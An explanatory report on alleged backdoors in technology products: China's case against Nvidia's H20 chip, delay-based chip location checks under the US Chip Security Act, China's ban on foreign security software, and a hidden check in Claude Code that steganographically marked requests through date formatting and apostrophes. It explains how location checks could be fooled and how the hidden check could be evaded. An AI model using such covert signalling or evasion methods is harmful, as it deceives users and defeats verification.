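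Nvidia answered the same evening in an email to the Chinese newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, saying its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

The CAC had in effect asked Nvidia to prove that the H20 had no hidden functions. An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors and runs firmware that only Nvidia can sign, so an inspection thorough enough to prove this would be extremely hard. But China could have tested for the specific abuses named in the notice more easily than the Crypto AG customers could have found a weakened cipher, because both location reports and remote shutdown commands require communication between the outside world and the chip or the computer around it. Engineers could isolate some H20s, as Ruter did with its buses, and record everything that passed in or out, though they might still miss a function that waits for a rare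 signal. If Chinese engineers ran such tests, the government has not published the results.

In August 2025, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV wrote that the H20 was unsafe and explained in general terms how a hardware backdoor might shut a chip down, but it did not demonstrate one in an H20.

The summons was not a penalty, and the laws the CAC cited allowed fines of at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a tiny sum for Nvidia. The greater danger was that a formal cybersecurity review might follow. The CAC had opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed. Some operators of important infrastructure had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. In that case too, the CAC did not publish the flaws it said it had found.

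### How a location check works

Most discussion of the American bill has concerned delay-based location verification, which uses the time a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that is built into it, and sends the result back. Another computer cannot answer on the chip's behalf unless it has the key.
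3. The server checks the signature and works out the greatest distance the messages could have travelled in the time.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. Because it has to go to the chip and back, each millisecond of the round trip adds about 100 km to the chip's possible distance from the server. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 km.

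Suppose a company says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a server in Singapore. If a chip replies to the server in 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 km of Singapore and so can't be in China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

Delays can only make a chip look further away than it is. Messages may take an indirect route or wait in a queue, and the chip needs time to sign its answer. A fast reply can therefore prove that a chip is not in China. A slow reply doesn't prove that it is, since the chip in Kuala Lumpur might take 30 milliseconds to answer because of a bad connection. Replies to several servers narrow down the location, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. The server's owner should also allow for radio and satellite links, which carry signals at nearly the speed of light, so a 10-millisecond reply over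 them could come from up to 1,500 km away.

Even under good conditions, the method is accurate only to about 20 miles (32 km), according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from its neighbour. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals do not get through data-centre walls, and smugglers can easily fake them.

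A smuggler could also disconnect the chip from the internet. The server would then receive no reply, which might justify sending an inspector but would not show where the chip went. A skilled attacker might extract the chip's secret key and have a computer in Malaysia answer for a chip in China. Location checks also would not stop a Chinese company from renting time on a chip in Malaysia, because the chip is where it should be.

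### What the check reveals, and how it differs from a kill switch

A successful check shows the server's owner which chip responded, that it was running and connected, and roughly where it was. It does not reveal the data the chip is processing, so it would not show what a Chinese company was training or what its customers were asking.

This information could still be sensitive. Regular checks on thousands of chips would show when a new data centre opened, how many of the chips it had and how fast it was growing. An intelligence agency would like to know this about a rival's AI industry, and a military laboratory would want to hide it. The risk to Chinese owners would depend on who ran the servers and who could see the records.

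A location check consists of a question and a signed answer. Unlike a kill switch, it includes no command that makes the chip stop. But a government could in effect add a kill switch by requiring each chip to have a licence to run, and refusing to renew the licence of any chip that failed the check. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and one of the House bill's sponsors, had proposed something like this. Early in May 2025 Reuters reported that he was preparing a bill to make the Commerce Department write rules on tracking chips and on preventing unlicensed ones from starting up.

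The Chip Security Act did not go as far as Foster's plan, but a Chinese official who had read about that plan could reasonably wonder what would follow. Nvidia also controls the firmware, so it could change what a chip does after the sale if the customer installs an update. These are sensible reasons for China to worry about relying on American chips in the long run, but they do not mean that H20s already had such a function in July 2025.

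### What the bill would require

The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have made the Commerce Department set standards for "chip security mechanisms" and given chipmakers 180 days after the bill became law to comply. It also declares that American technology should be the foundation of AI around the world, an aim that would suffer if foreign customers decided they couldn't trust tracked chips.

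The bill does not say which method companies should use. According to *The Chip Security Act*, a Foundation for American Innovation paper that supports the bill, they could choose any workable software, firmware or hardware, and potentially on-site inspections. They would have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up anywhere other than the location on its export licence. Transformer pointed out that the bill required neither a kill switch nor a backdoor.

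A House committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". The department can demand only techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law, so it could not require a tracking system that nobody had yet built. Periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site also count as a mechanism. If the department accepted these, a company could comply without its chips sending any signal.

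For a foreign buyer who fears hidden functions, an audit is in one way easier to accept, because the buyer can see the auditor and control where they go. But the buyer must still let in someone who is checking compliance with US export rules. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience and has not researched the bill deeply, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced. Owners who know when the auditors are coming could bring smuggled chips back for the day or move incriminating equipment out. Her criticism is fair even so, and the Commerce Department could address it by requiring visits at short notice.

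### Nvidia's objections and the supporters' replies

On 5 August 2025, Nvidia published its full reply to the accusations, the statement denying backdoors and kill switches. In it, Nvidia addressed Washington as well as Beijing. The same day, Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that American officials were discussing software or physical changes to make chips easier to track.

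Nvidia's main argument was that a built-in way to disable its chips would be a security risk, creating a single point of failure for the hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars that use them. It said an attacker who learned to use the mechanism could do enormous damage, and owners could not remove it. Nvidia compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It said companies should fix vulnerabilities, as they did with Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws researchers found in ordinary computer processors, and that nobody should create new ones on purpose.

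Nvidia also cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government announced in 1993. The chip scrambled phone calls, but the government kept copies of the keys so it could listen in with legal authority. Researchers found flaws in the system, users did not trust it, and it failed. This history supports Nvidia's point about trust. It gives less support to the warning about hackers, because the best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out. A similar flaw in location checks would let a smuggler fool the server.

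These arguments work well against a kill switch, including Foster's plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting, but less well against the Chip Security Act. Software that answers a timed message could have a bug, like any software, but an attacker who sent a false message would normally get only a signed reply. Nvidia's statement was mostly about remote shutdown and hardly covered location checks separately. It did defend optional diagnostic and monitoring software used with customers' "knowledge and consent". Customers would know about a check that American law required, but they might not consent to it.

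Industry groups focused on cost and practicality. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade bodies told a House committee that the tracking requirements were "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review before any law. Some critics said that 180 days was unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years.

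Supporters replied that chipmakers might not need to change the design. James Petrie, a specialist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documents showed the necessary key was already in its processors. Researchers had demonstrated delay-based checks on the H100, an Nvidia chip from the same generation as the H20. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, estimated that rolling out the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the whole system could be ready in as little as six months. It expected the checks to need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even if these estimates are several times too low, the cost would be small compared with the value of the chips.

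The CAIS Action Fund, an American group that campaigns for AI safety laws, complained that the trade associations wanted proof the technology worked globally before anyone deployed it globally. It said Nvidia itself had called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". Google already tracks its own AI chips in its data centres, according to two sources cited by Reuters. That is easier than tracking chips whose owners may be trying to deceive the checker, so Google's experience does not fully resolve the industry's doubts.

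The commercial objection is the hardest to dismiss. Nvidia feared that foreign customers would stop trusting American chips, and the H20 dispute suggests that even a bill that hasn't passed could have this effect, or at least give a government a convenient reason to discourage purchases. Supporters could reply that Chinese chips were far behind in quality and supply, so most customers outside China would accept a location check to get the better chip.

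### Chinese decisions on Nvidia's chips

China never announced a formal ban on the H20. In August 2025 news organisations reported that officials had discouraged Chinese companies from using it, particularly for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product for the Chinese market. In November Reuters reported that China had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Officials did not publish evidence of a backdoor to support any of these measures.

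The next dispute was over the H200, a much more powerful chip that President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell in China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department set out rules for considering licences case by case. Later that month, according to press reports, China approved the first imports, for a few of its largest technology companies. The approvals count against the theory that Beijing thought it had found a backdoor in the H20, because the two chips belong to the same generation and share so much of their design that a backdoor in one would make the other highly suspect. China might still have accepted the risk for commercial data centres while keeping both chips away from government work.

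The approvals did not restore Nvidia's position in China. By December 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). It made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its most recent quarter, but told investors not to expect any revenue from the country.

### Why China might have acted

Chinese officials had reason to worry about security. The NSA had secretly modified American routers on their way to customers, and the US government was now openly considering functions in exported chips that would report to it. The Ministry of State Security had also issued its warning before the summons, so more than one agency was worried. On this reading, the CAC treated Nvidia as the Commerce Department had treated Kaspersky, acting on what a supplier from a rival state could do and what its government could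 make it do.

The measures also helped Chinese chipmakers. Companies that could not buy an Nvidia chip had more reason to buy one from Huawei or Cambricon, another Chinese designer, and China was reportedly trying to triple its production of AI chips. American officials had given China a reason to restrict H20 sales by saying that they would hold Huawei back. The order to state-funded data centres fits a motive of protecting domestic chipmakers, because it covered foreign chips in general, whether or not anyone had accused them of containing a backdoor. It also fits a security motive, since data centres with public money may do sensitive work. The January approvals suggest that protection had limits, since the largest Chinese AI companies needed more computing power than domestic suppliers could provide.

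The dispute may also have helped China in trade negotiations. China and the United States had held talks in Stockholm just before the summons, which put pressure on the American side while leaving the CAC free to drop the matter or escalate to a formal review. The review of Micron had led to direct discussions between senior American politicians and the Chinese government. But nobody has identified a Chinese demand linked to the H20 accusation. China's commerce ministry also denied that the United States had resumed H20 sales at China's request, possibly to avoid having to offer something in return.

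Officials probably had more than one of these motives, and different agencies may have cared about different ones. Industrial policy explains the later decisions on purchases better than the alleged backdoor does, because the restrictions extended well beyond the H20 and were partly relaxed when companies needed better chips. The worry about backdoors in future American chips was plausible, but the claim that the H20 has one remains unproved.

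### The bill and Nvidia's tracking software in 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the revised Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote that day, but The Lobby News' bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*, lists a recorded vote of 42–0. Both may be right, because committees sometimes approve a bill by voice and hold a recorded vote later. Neither account suggests any opposition.

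The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying out the bill would cost the government only about $12 million through 2031, if Congress provided the money. In June Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's main House sponsor, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill for 2027. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would have the Commerce Department start by assessing possible mechanisms, consulting other departments and the public.

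Meanwhile, Nvidia was building software that could do much of what the bill's supporters wanted. In December 2025, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the company had privately demonstrated an optional update that could indicate which country a chip was in. The update used the delay in communicating with servers, along with the chips' confidential-computing features, which are designed to protect data during processing. Nvidia announced the product, Fleet Intelligence, that month as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance. The following March, the Semiconductor Industry Association still described the bill's requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

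Foster gave a different account of Nvidia's view in MIT Technology Review's *Nvidia privately confirmed it could track chips* (12 November 2026), saying that the company's representatives had told him they could meet the bill's requirements. When he raised technical safeguards, they replied, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). "They never put anything in writing," he added, a remark also quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

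This is one politician's memory of private conversations about a bill he sponsors, but it is quite credible because Nvidia had already built the software. One of the CAC's claims also looks better than it did in 2025, because the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips was fairly close to ready. But Nvidia's ability to write tracking software doesn't mean it hid any in its earlier products, and Foster did not say that it had. He also told the magazine that he planned to propose a stricter law in 2027 requiring licences to operate advanced AI chips.

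On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require non-American "neoclouds", companies that rent out computing on AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence. The software would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Commerce Department's export-control office. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The company had come under heavy political pressure that month over Chinese access to its products. Bloomberg assessed the new policy as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

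Fleet Intelligence has no announced remote shutdown function, so requiring it does not contradict Nvidia's denial of kill switches. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is open source, which lets customers read its code but not inspect the chip's own firmware. But in August 2025 Nvidia defended monitoring software partly on the grounds that it was optional. Nvidia will now require these customers to use Fleet Intelligence as a condition of doing business, and its records will help the US government enforce its rules.

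Some customers may not mind the software. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would gladly use it if doing so helped its customers get approval for chips. He also worried that new American rules were "vilifying an entire region".

Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to a company that refused. According to Voltgrid News, Fleet Intelligence relies on attestation, a signed statement by a chip about what it is and what software it runs, and Nvidia supports this only on its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H20 is older than both. The software may therefore do little about chips already smuggled into China, and it may do nothing to establish whether the H20s there are safe.

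By early December the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported on 10 November that the act was one of three chip measures Congress might add to the defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to include them, Faisal reported. Huang told Scott's committee the same day that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, a clear change from his position in 2025. Another of the three measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

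Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, and the Commerce Department would still have to choose among location signals, audits and other methods. If the department chose signals, China's regulator would be able to cite an actual legal requirement the next time it questioned an American chip.

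## China's 2026 actions against American security software and Claude Code

In January 2026 Chinese authorities told companies to stop using security software from 16 firms, nearly all American or Israeli, but published no evidence for the order. In July a government vulnerability database warned that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained a backdoor. The warning concerned hidden code that Anthropic admitted it had written to catch unauthorised resellers and companies copying its models, though the code did much less than the word "backdoor" suggests.

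### The order to replace foreign security software

The January order became public through leaks. Three people briefed on it told Reuters that the authorities feared the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad (The Jakarta Post, *Beijing tells firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software, sources say*, 2026). Under the directive, which Bloomberg saw, organisations were to check whether they used products from the listed firms and replace them with Chinese ones by the first half of 2026 (Lee, *China bans cybersecurity products from top US, Israeli firms*, 2026).

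The two news agencies named the same 16 companies. These include Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Israel's Check Point, which are best known for firewalls; CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed millions of computers in 2024; and VMware, Mandiant and McAfee. Another of the 16, Imperva, has belonged to the French defence company Thales since 2023.

The directive accused the firms of ties to intelligence agencies but gave no evidence and did not explain what was wrong with their products. In a notice dated 19 December 2025, which Bloomberg also saw, China's securities regulator said recent work had found "security issues" in products from Palo Alto Networks, "a company with a US-Western intelligence background". "Security issues" could mean a deliberate backdoor or the kind of accidental flaw that every firewall maker sometimes has to fix.

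The claim about intelligence ties has some basis, as the Jakarta Post notes that such firms often employ intelligence veterans and usually work closely with their own countries' defence establishments. Several of the listed firms had also accused China of hacking, which China denies. Check Point published a report in December on an attack against a European government office, and Palo Alto published one in September on attempts to hack diplomats. A company that investigates Chinese hackers could learn a lot from having its software on Chinese networks. An American product might collect Chinese hacking tools, as Kaspersky's antivirus collected the NSA's, even if no one intended espionage.

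Commercial and diplomatic motives are plausible too. China has been trying to replace Western technology for years, and the order would send business to Chinese security companies such as 360 Security Technology and Neusoft. The two governments were also preparing for President Trump to visit Beijing in April.

The order changed very little for some firms. Recorded Future, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Claroty said they did not sell in China, and McAfee said it made products for individuals and families. The list may therefore have been based more on the firms' reputations than on what Chinese companies had installed, although a foreign company's Chinese branch could well use the same software as its head office. Fortinet and Broadcom had more to lose. Fortinet had three offices in mainland China, and Broadcom, which owns VMware, listed six locations there. Gil Geron, chief executive of the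 Israeli firm Orca Security, said that nobody had notified his company and that denying organisations defensive tools would be "a step in the wrong direction".

It is unclear how many organisations complied. Reuters could not establish how many had received the notice, and China's internet regulator and industry ministry did not answer its questions. The news reports mention no penalty for missing the deadline.

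China's reasoning is very similar to the US Commerce Department's 2024 case against Kaspersky, which also relied on data going abroad and a foreign government's influence, without proof of misuse. The American process was much more open, since the department published its reasons and let Kaspersky respond before it decided.

### Microsoft's limits on early warnings to Chinese firms

In 2025 Microsoft restricted what it gave Chinese security firms through its Microsoft Active Protections Program, because it did not trust what would happen to the information. Through the program, Microsoft tells security companies about flaws in its products shortly before it releases the fixes, so that they can write protections for their own customers. An attacker could use the same details to break into computers before their owners can install the fix.

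In July 2025 hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, a Microsoft program that organisations use to share documents. Microsoft attributed some of the attacks to groups linked to the Chinese state. The attacks began around the time Microsoft sent its partners details of the flaws, and the company investigated whether a partner had leaked them. It has not published a finding that a Chinese partner did, but in 2012 it expelled one, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

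Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Microsoft would no longer give "proof-of-concept" code, a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, to members in countries, including China, that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. Those members would instead get a general written description at the same time as the fix.

Chinese rules in force since 2021 give companies two days to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry's vulnerability database, which later issued the warning about Claude Code. The rules mainly cover companies' own products, so they did not plainly oblige a Chinese antivirus firm to hand over what Microsoft had told it in confidence. But Microsoft could not stop the government from asking the firm for it. An honest Chinese partner could do little to remove this worry, just as Kaspersky could not free itself from Russian law.

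Microsoft responded by sharing only the less dangerous part of the information. Chinese security companies now have no head start on attackers, which leaves Windows users in China less protected.

### Why Anthropic was looking for Chinese users

Anthropic blocks users and companies in China from its products. People there can still use the products through a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from, or through another company's server, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). Some of these servers belong to unauthorised resellers. Belanger (2026) reported in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* that The Washington Post had found subscriptions that can cost $100 a month being sold for as little as $12.

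Anthropic also wanted to prevent distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company might send Claude millions of questions and programming tasks, then train its own model to produce similar answers. Without Claude's weights, the company can't make an exact copy, but it may gain some of Claude's abilities much more cheaply than by developing them itself.

Securing Claude's weights does not prevent distillation, because a company that distils Claude uses it just as a paying customer does. The developer has to work out which customers are collecting answers to train a rival model. Resellers make that harder because they can send many people's requests through accounts that appear to be outside China.

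Anthropic had accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its models. In June 2026 it accused the Chinese technology group Alibaba of the largest such attack it knew of. It made the accusation in a letter that Reuters saw and that AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026) describes. Alibaba had not commented by early July.

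There is some independent evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. Belanger cites research from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences that found "substantial evidence of distillation" in most of the Chinese models it tested. One of Alibaba's Qwen models sometimes identified itself as Claude. This may be a sign of distillation, but a model could also learn to do this from Claude's answers posted online. Distillation is not illegal, and leading American companies do it too, but using Claude this way breaks Anthropic's terms.

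### What the hidden check did

At the end of June 2026, two people described an undisclosed check inside Claude Code. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 with exposing it first. A developer who goes by Thereallo examined the program for privacy reasons and published the relevant code in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026).

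Claude Code normally sends its requests straight to Anthropic's servers. Users can enter a different address, which many companies do so that their employees' requests pass through an internal gateway. A reseller's customers do the same in order to use the reseller's server. The check did nothing if the user had left the address alone. If the user had changed it to a server outside Anthropic, the program asked three questions:

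1. Is the computer's time zone set to Shanghai or Urumqi?
2. Is the address on a hidden list of internet domains? The list had 147 entries, including Chinese technology companies, AI laboratories and services that resell Claude, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户*.
3. Does the address contain a term associated with a Chinese AI company, such as "deepseek" or "zhipu"?

The program encoded the answers in a sentence giving today's date, which it sent with the user's request. If the time zone was Chinese, the date used slashes instead of hyphens. The other two answers determined which of four almost identical apostrophes appeared in "Today's". Hiding a message inside something ordinary is called steganography. Anthropic had also scrambled the list of domains so that a simple text search of the program would not find it.

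Each marked request therefore carried the answers to three yes-or-no questions. The published code did not copy the user's files or let anyone send commands to the computer. Thereallo called it "not a malicious feature".

The code also missed many of the people it might seem to target. A programmer in Shanghai who used a VPN and kept Claude Code's default server address would not have triggered it. If a user had changed the address to another server, the markers could reach Anthropic only if that server forwarded the request. If someone had connected Claude Code to a Chinese company's own model, the markers would have gone to that company instead. Press reports that described the code as tracking users in China made it sound broader than it was.

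### What Anthropic admitted

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed the check on X on 30 June. He described it as "an experiment we launched in March", meant to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said the team had since introduced stronger protections, had been meaning to remove the check for a while, and would do so in the next day's release.

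LegitMichel777 traced the check back to version 2.1.91, which came out on 2 April. The release notes for that version did not mention it.

Shihipar's posts established who wrote the code and why, but he did not say how well it had worked, how many requests it had marked, or what Anthropic did to the accounts that sent them. A week later the company had still not published a detailed explanation, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026). Chen (2026) reported in *Alibaba Is Said to Ban Staff From Using Claude Code* that many users had complained since late June about Anthropic suspending their accounts without warning. The check may have contributed to the suspensions, but nobody has shown that it did.

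Malwarebytes, a security company, suggested that Anthropic might have been responding to the US government's decision on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models. This can't be the original reason for the check, which was already more than two months old by then.

### What Alibaba and the Chinese database alleged

Alibaba reacted first, telling employees on 2 July that Claude Code carried "back-door risks" and that they could not use it in the office from 10 July, according to *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026). Alibaba owns Shen's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, which had seen the internal notice. Alibaba also reportedly told staff to remove Claude models from company computers, according to *Alibaba reportedly bans Claude Code for employees, citing security concerns* (Hsiao, 2026).

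Alibaba had other reasons to stop using Claude Code. It recommended that staff switch to Qoder, its own competing coding product. The hidden list also included one of Alibaba's corporate domains, so the check could have identified employees who used Claude Code through a company gateway. This would have been awkward because Anthropic had just accused Alibaba of distillation. An anonymous source told Reuters that Alibaba could face legal and compliance risks if Anthropic caught it breaking the terms of use. Guo Tao, an AI specialist whom Chen interviewed, thought Alibaba was worried both that its research data might leak and that Anthropic could trace it.

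The government's warning followed on 8 July from the National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), which belongs to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The NVDB wrote that versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 of Claude Code contained a serious backdoor risk. It said a built-in monitoring mechanism could send sensitive information, such as the user's region and identity, to a remote server without consent. It advised organisations to uninstall these versions or upgrade to one without the code, and to watch for development tools sending sensitive data out of their networks. The Chinese text of the warning appears in 每日经济新闻's *工信部发布关于防范AI编程工具Claude Code安全后门隐患的风险提示* (2026).

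Much of the NVDB's warning was accurate. The program contained a monitoring mechanism, users had not agreed to it, and the range of versions fits what the researchers found. The description of the data was less fair. A time zone is only a rough clue to where somebody is, and the three hidden answers did not include a name or account number. Anthropic could presumably connect them to the account that made the request, though for a reseller's customer that might be the reseller's account. The code that Thereallo published shows that Claude Code could also send the user's email address along with the date, in plain text. The NVDB did not specify which identifiers it meant.

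The NVDB's warning was still much better supported than the January order or the accusation against Nvidia's H20. The NVDB gave version numbers and described a mechanism that outsiders could look for. It also treated the problem as fixable by an update, so organisations that followed its advice could keep using an American tool. CGTN (2026) reported that the NVDB had already warned in February about another AI agent, the open-source OpenClaw, which was vulnerable to attack if users set it up badly.

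Anthropic replied that users in China were never supposed to be using Claude Code, according to *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026). This is a fair point about who was entitled to the product, but it does not explain why Anthropic kept the check secret. The code was also on the computers of customers outside China whom Anthropic had nothing against. A company can close the account of a customer who breaks its rules, but the violation does not obviously give it permission to hide code on the customer's machine.

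Anthropic did not want Alibaba's engineers to use Claude Code, and from 10 July Alibaba also wanted them to stop using it.

### Whether it was a backdoor

The check is better described as "undisclosed telemetry" than as a backdoor. It sent out a little information but gave nobody access, so it did not meet even NIST's looser definition of a backdoor. Anthropic described the code as an anti-abuse experiment, according to McCann (2026) in *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute*.

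There is a reasonable case for using a stronger word. Claude Code can read files and run commands on a programmer's computer, and LegitMichel777 argued that a company willing to hide one function there could hide a worse one, such as remote control or data theft. But users grant this access knowingly, and the check did not extend it. The episode is evidence that Anthropic is willing to hide things from its users, which should make people somewhat more suspicious of the rest of the program, though it is not evidence that the program contains anything worse.

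Claude Code's normal operation posed a larger risk to Alibaba's data, and this was never hidden. Claude runs on Anthropic's servers, so Claude Code has to send them parts of the program the user is working on. Each request from an Alibaba engineer could have contained company source code, which is far more sensitive than the computer's time zone. Upgrading, as the NVDB advised, would not change this. Anthropic can also cut off any user by closing their account, without needing a hidden kill switch. A Chinese company could sensibly have banned Claude Code for either reason before anyone found the check.

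### What the secrecy cost

Anthropic had an understandable reason for hiding the check, since resellers who knew about the markers could have removed them before passing requests on. Banks keep some fraud-detection methods private for similar reasons.

The code was on users' own computers, where anyone with the right skills could take it apart. It stayed secret for about three months. Even then, a company that suspected a check could have avoided it by changing its time zone and using an unfamiliar address. Thereallo thought serious adversaries would easily get around the check, and that it would mostly catch ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate set-ups. Anthropic may have caught some careless resellers, but it is impossible to tell how many without figures from the company.

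Thereallo suggested that Anthropic could have sent the same information in a documented part of each request and mentioned it in the release notes. This would have been more honest but less effective, since a reseller could delete that part. Anthropic could also have told users that Claude Code looked for unauthorised gateways, while keeping the list of domains and the form of the markers private. Resellers would have known to look for something, but customers could have decided whether to accept the check, and the check would have been much harder to present as a scandal.

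The damage to trust is difficult to measure. In Thereallo's view, hiding the signal "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". Expectations of Anthropic were also unusually high, because it had refused to let the US government use Claude to surveil Americans. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic had already apologised in June for another hidden measure, which made its Claude Fable 5 model less helpful to people developing advanced AI models. It said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the measure visible.

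Distrust may also weaken security. Malwarebytes advised worried developers not to accept automatic updates to AI tools without at least a quick review. This is sensible if a maker has hidden something in an earlier update, but it also delays fixes for genuine flaws.

The check also strengthened China's case against American technology in general. When China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia in 2025, it could cite only what American politicians had proposed and what experts thought was possible. A year later, Chinese officials had a confirmed example of an American company hiding code in its product to look for signs of Chinese use. That example makes general assurances from American suppliers less convincing, though it does not show that Nvidia did anything similar.

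## What the cases have in common and where they differ

How severely a government responded in these cases had little to do with how good the public evidence was.

| Case | Access | Harm alleged | Public evidence | Remedy offered | Outcome | Commercial interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky antivirus | Control of the customer's computer, constant updates | Spying and sabotage for Russia | The software collected NSA files; no proof that it did so for Russia | Swiss servers, source-code review, changes to US staffing | US ban on sales in 2024 | Rival antivirus firms stood to gain |
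| Huawei network equipment | Carries phone and internet traffic | Spying and sabotage for China | Hundreds of flaws, which British officials did not blame on China | A permanent inspection centre | Britain ordered its removal from 5G by the end of 2027 | Ericsson and Nokia stood to gain, British operators to lose |
| Crypto AG cipher machines | Handled messages before scrambling them | Deliberately weak ciphers | CIA history, German papers, Swiss inquiry | Replacement ciphers, some also weakened | Sales continued for decades | Crypto AG earned money from the governments it exposed |
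| Cisco routers intercepted by the NSA | Carry network traffic | Implants added in transit | Leaked NSA documents and a photograph | Deliveries to unconnected addresses | Cisco asked for limits on surveillance | Cisco risked losing foreign sales |
| American nuclear locks for Pakistan | Can block the weapon from firing | A hidden way to disable weapons | None | Fences, alarms and training instead | Pakistan probably built its own locks | Very small |
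| Nvidia H20 | Processes AI data, runs firmware that only Nvidia can sign | Tracking and remote shutdown | None for the H20 | A public denial | China discouraged purchases | Chinese chipmakers stood to gain |
| Foreign security software in China | Deep access to computers and networks | Sending secrets abroad | None | None known | Order to replace it by mid-2026 | Chinese security firms stood to gain |
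| Claude Code | Reads files and runs commands | A "backdoor" that reports on users | A hidden check, which Anthropic confirmed | Removal of the check | Alibaba banned the tool; officials advised an upgrade | Alibaba sells a competing tool; Anthropic wanted to stop distillation |

The strongest evidence is against Crypto AG, but it came out two years after the operation ended. China, by contrast, ordered the replacement of 16 companies' security software without publishing any evidence. Part of the reason is that governments usually have to choose a supplier long before anyone leaks its secrets.

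No buyer's inspection produced public proof of a deliberate backdoor in any of these cases. Claude Code comes closest to an exception, because outsiders found the hidden check by taking the program apart on their own computers.

### Why reassurance so often fails

Honest suppliers deny wrongdoing, and so do nearly all dishonest ones, so a buyer learns very little from a denial. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that a product contains a backdoor. Out of 100 such products, 20 would have one. The suppliers of the other 80 would all deny it, and so would perhaps 19 of the 20 dishonest suppliers. After hearing a denial, the buyer should still put the chance at 19 in 99, or about 19%.

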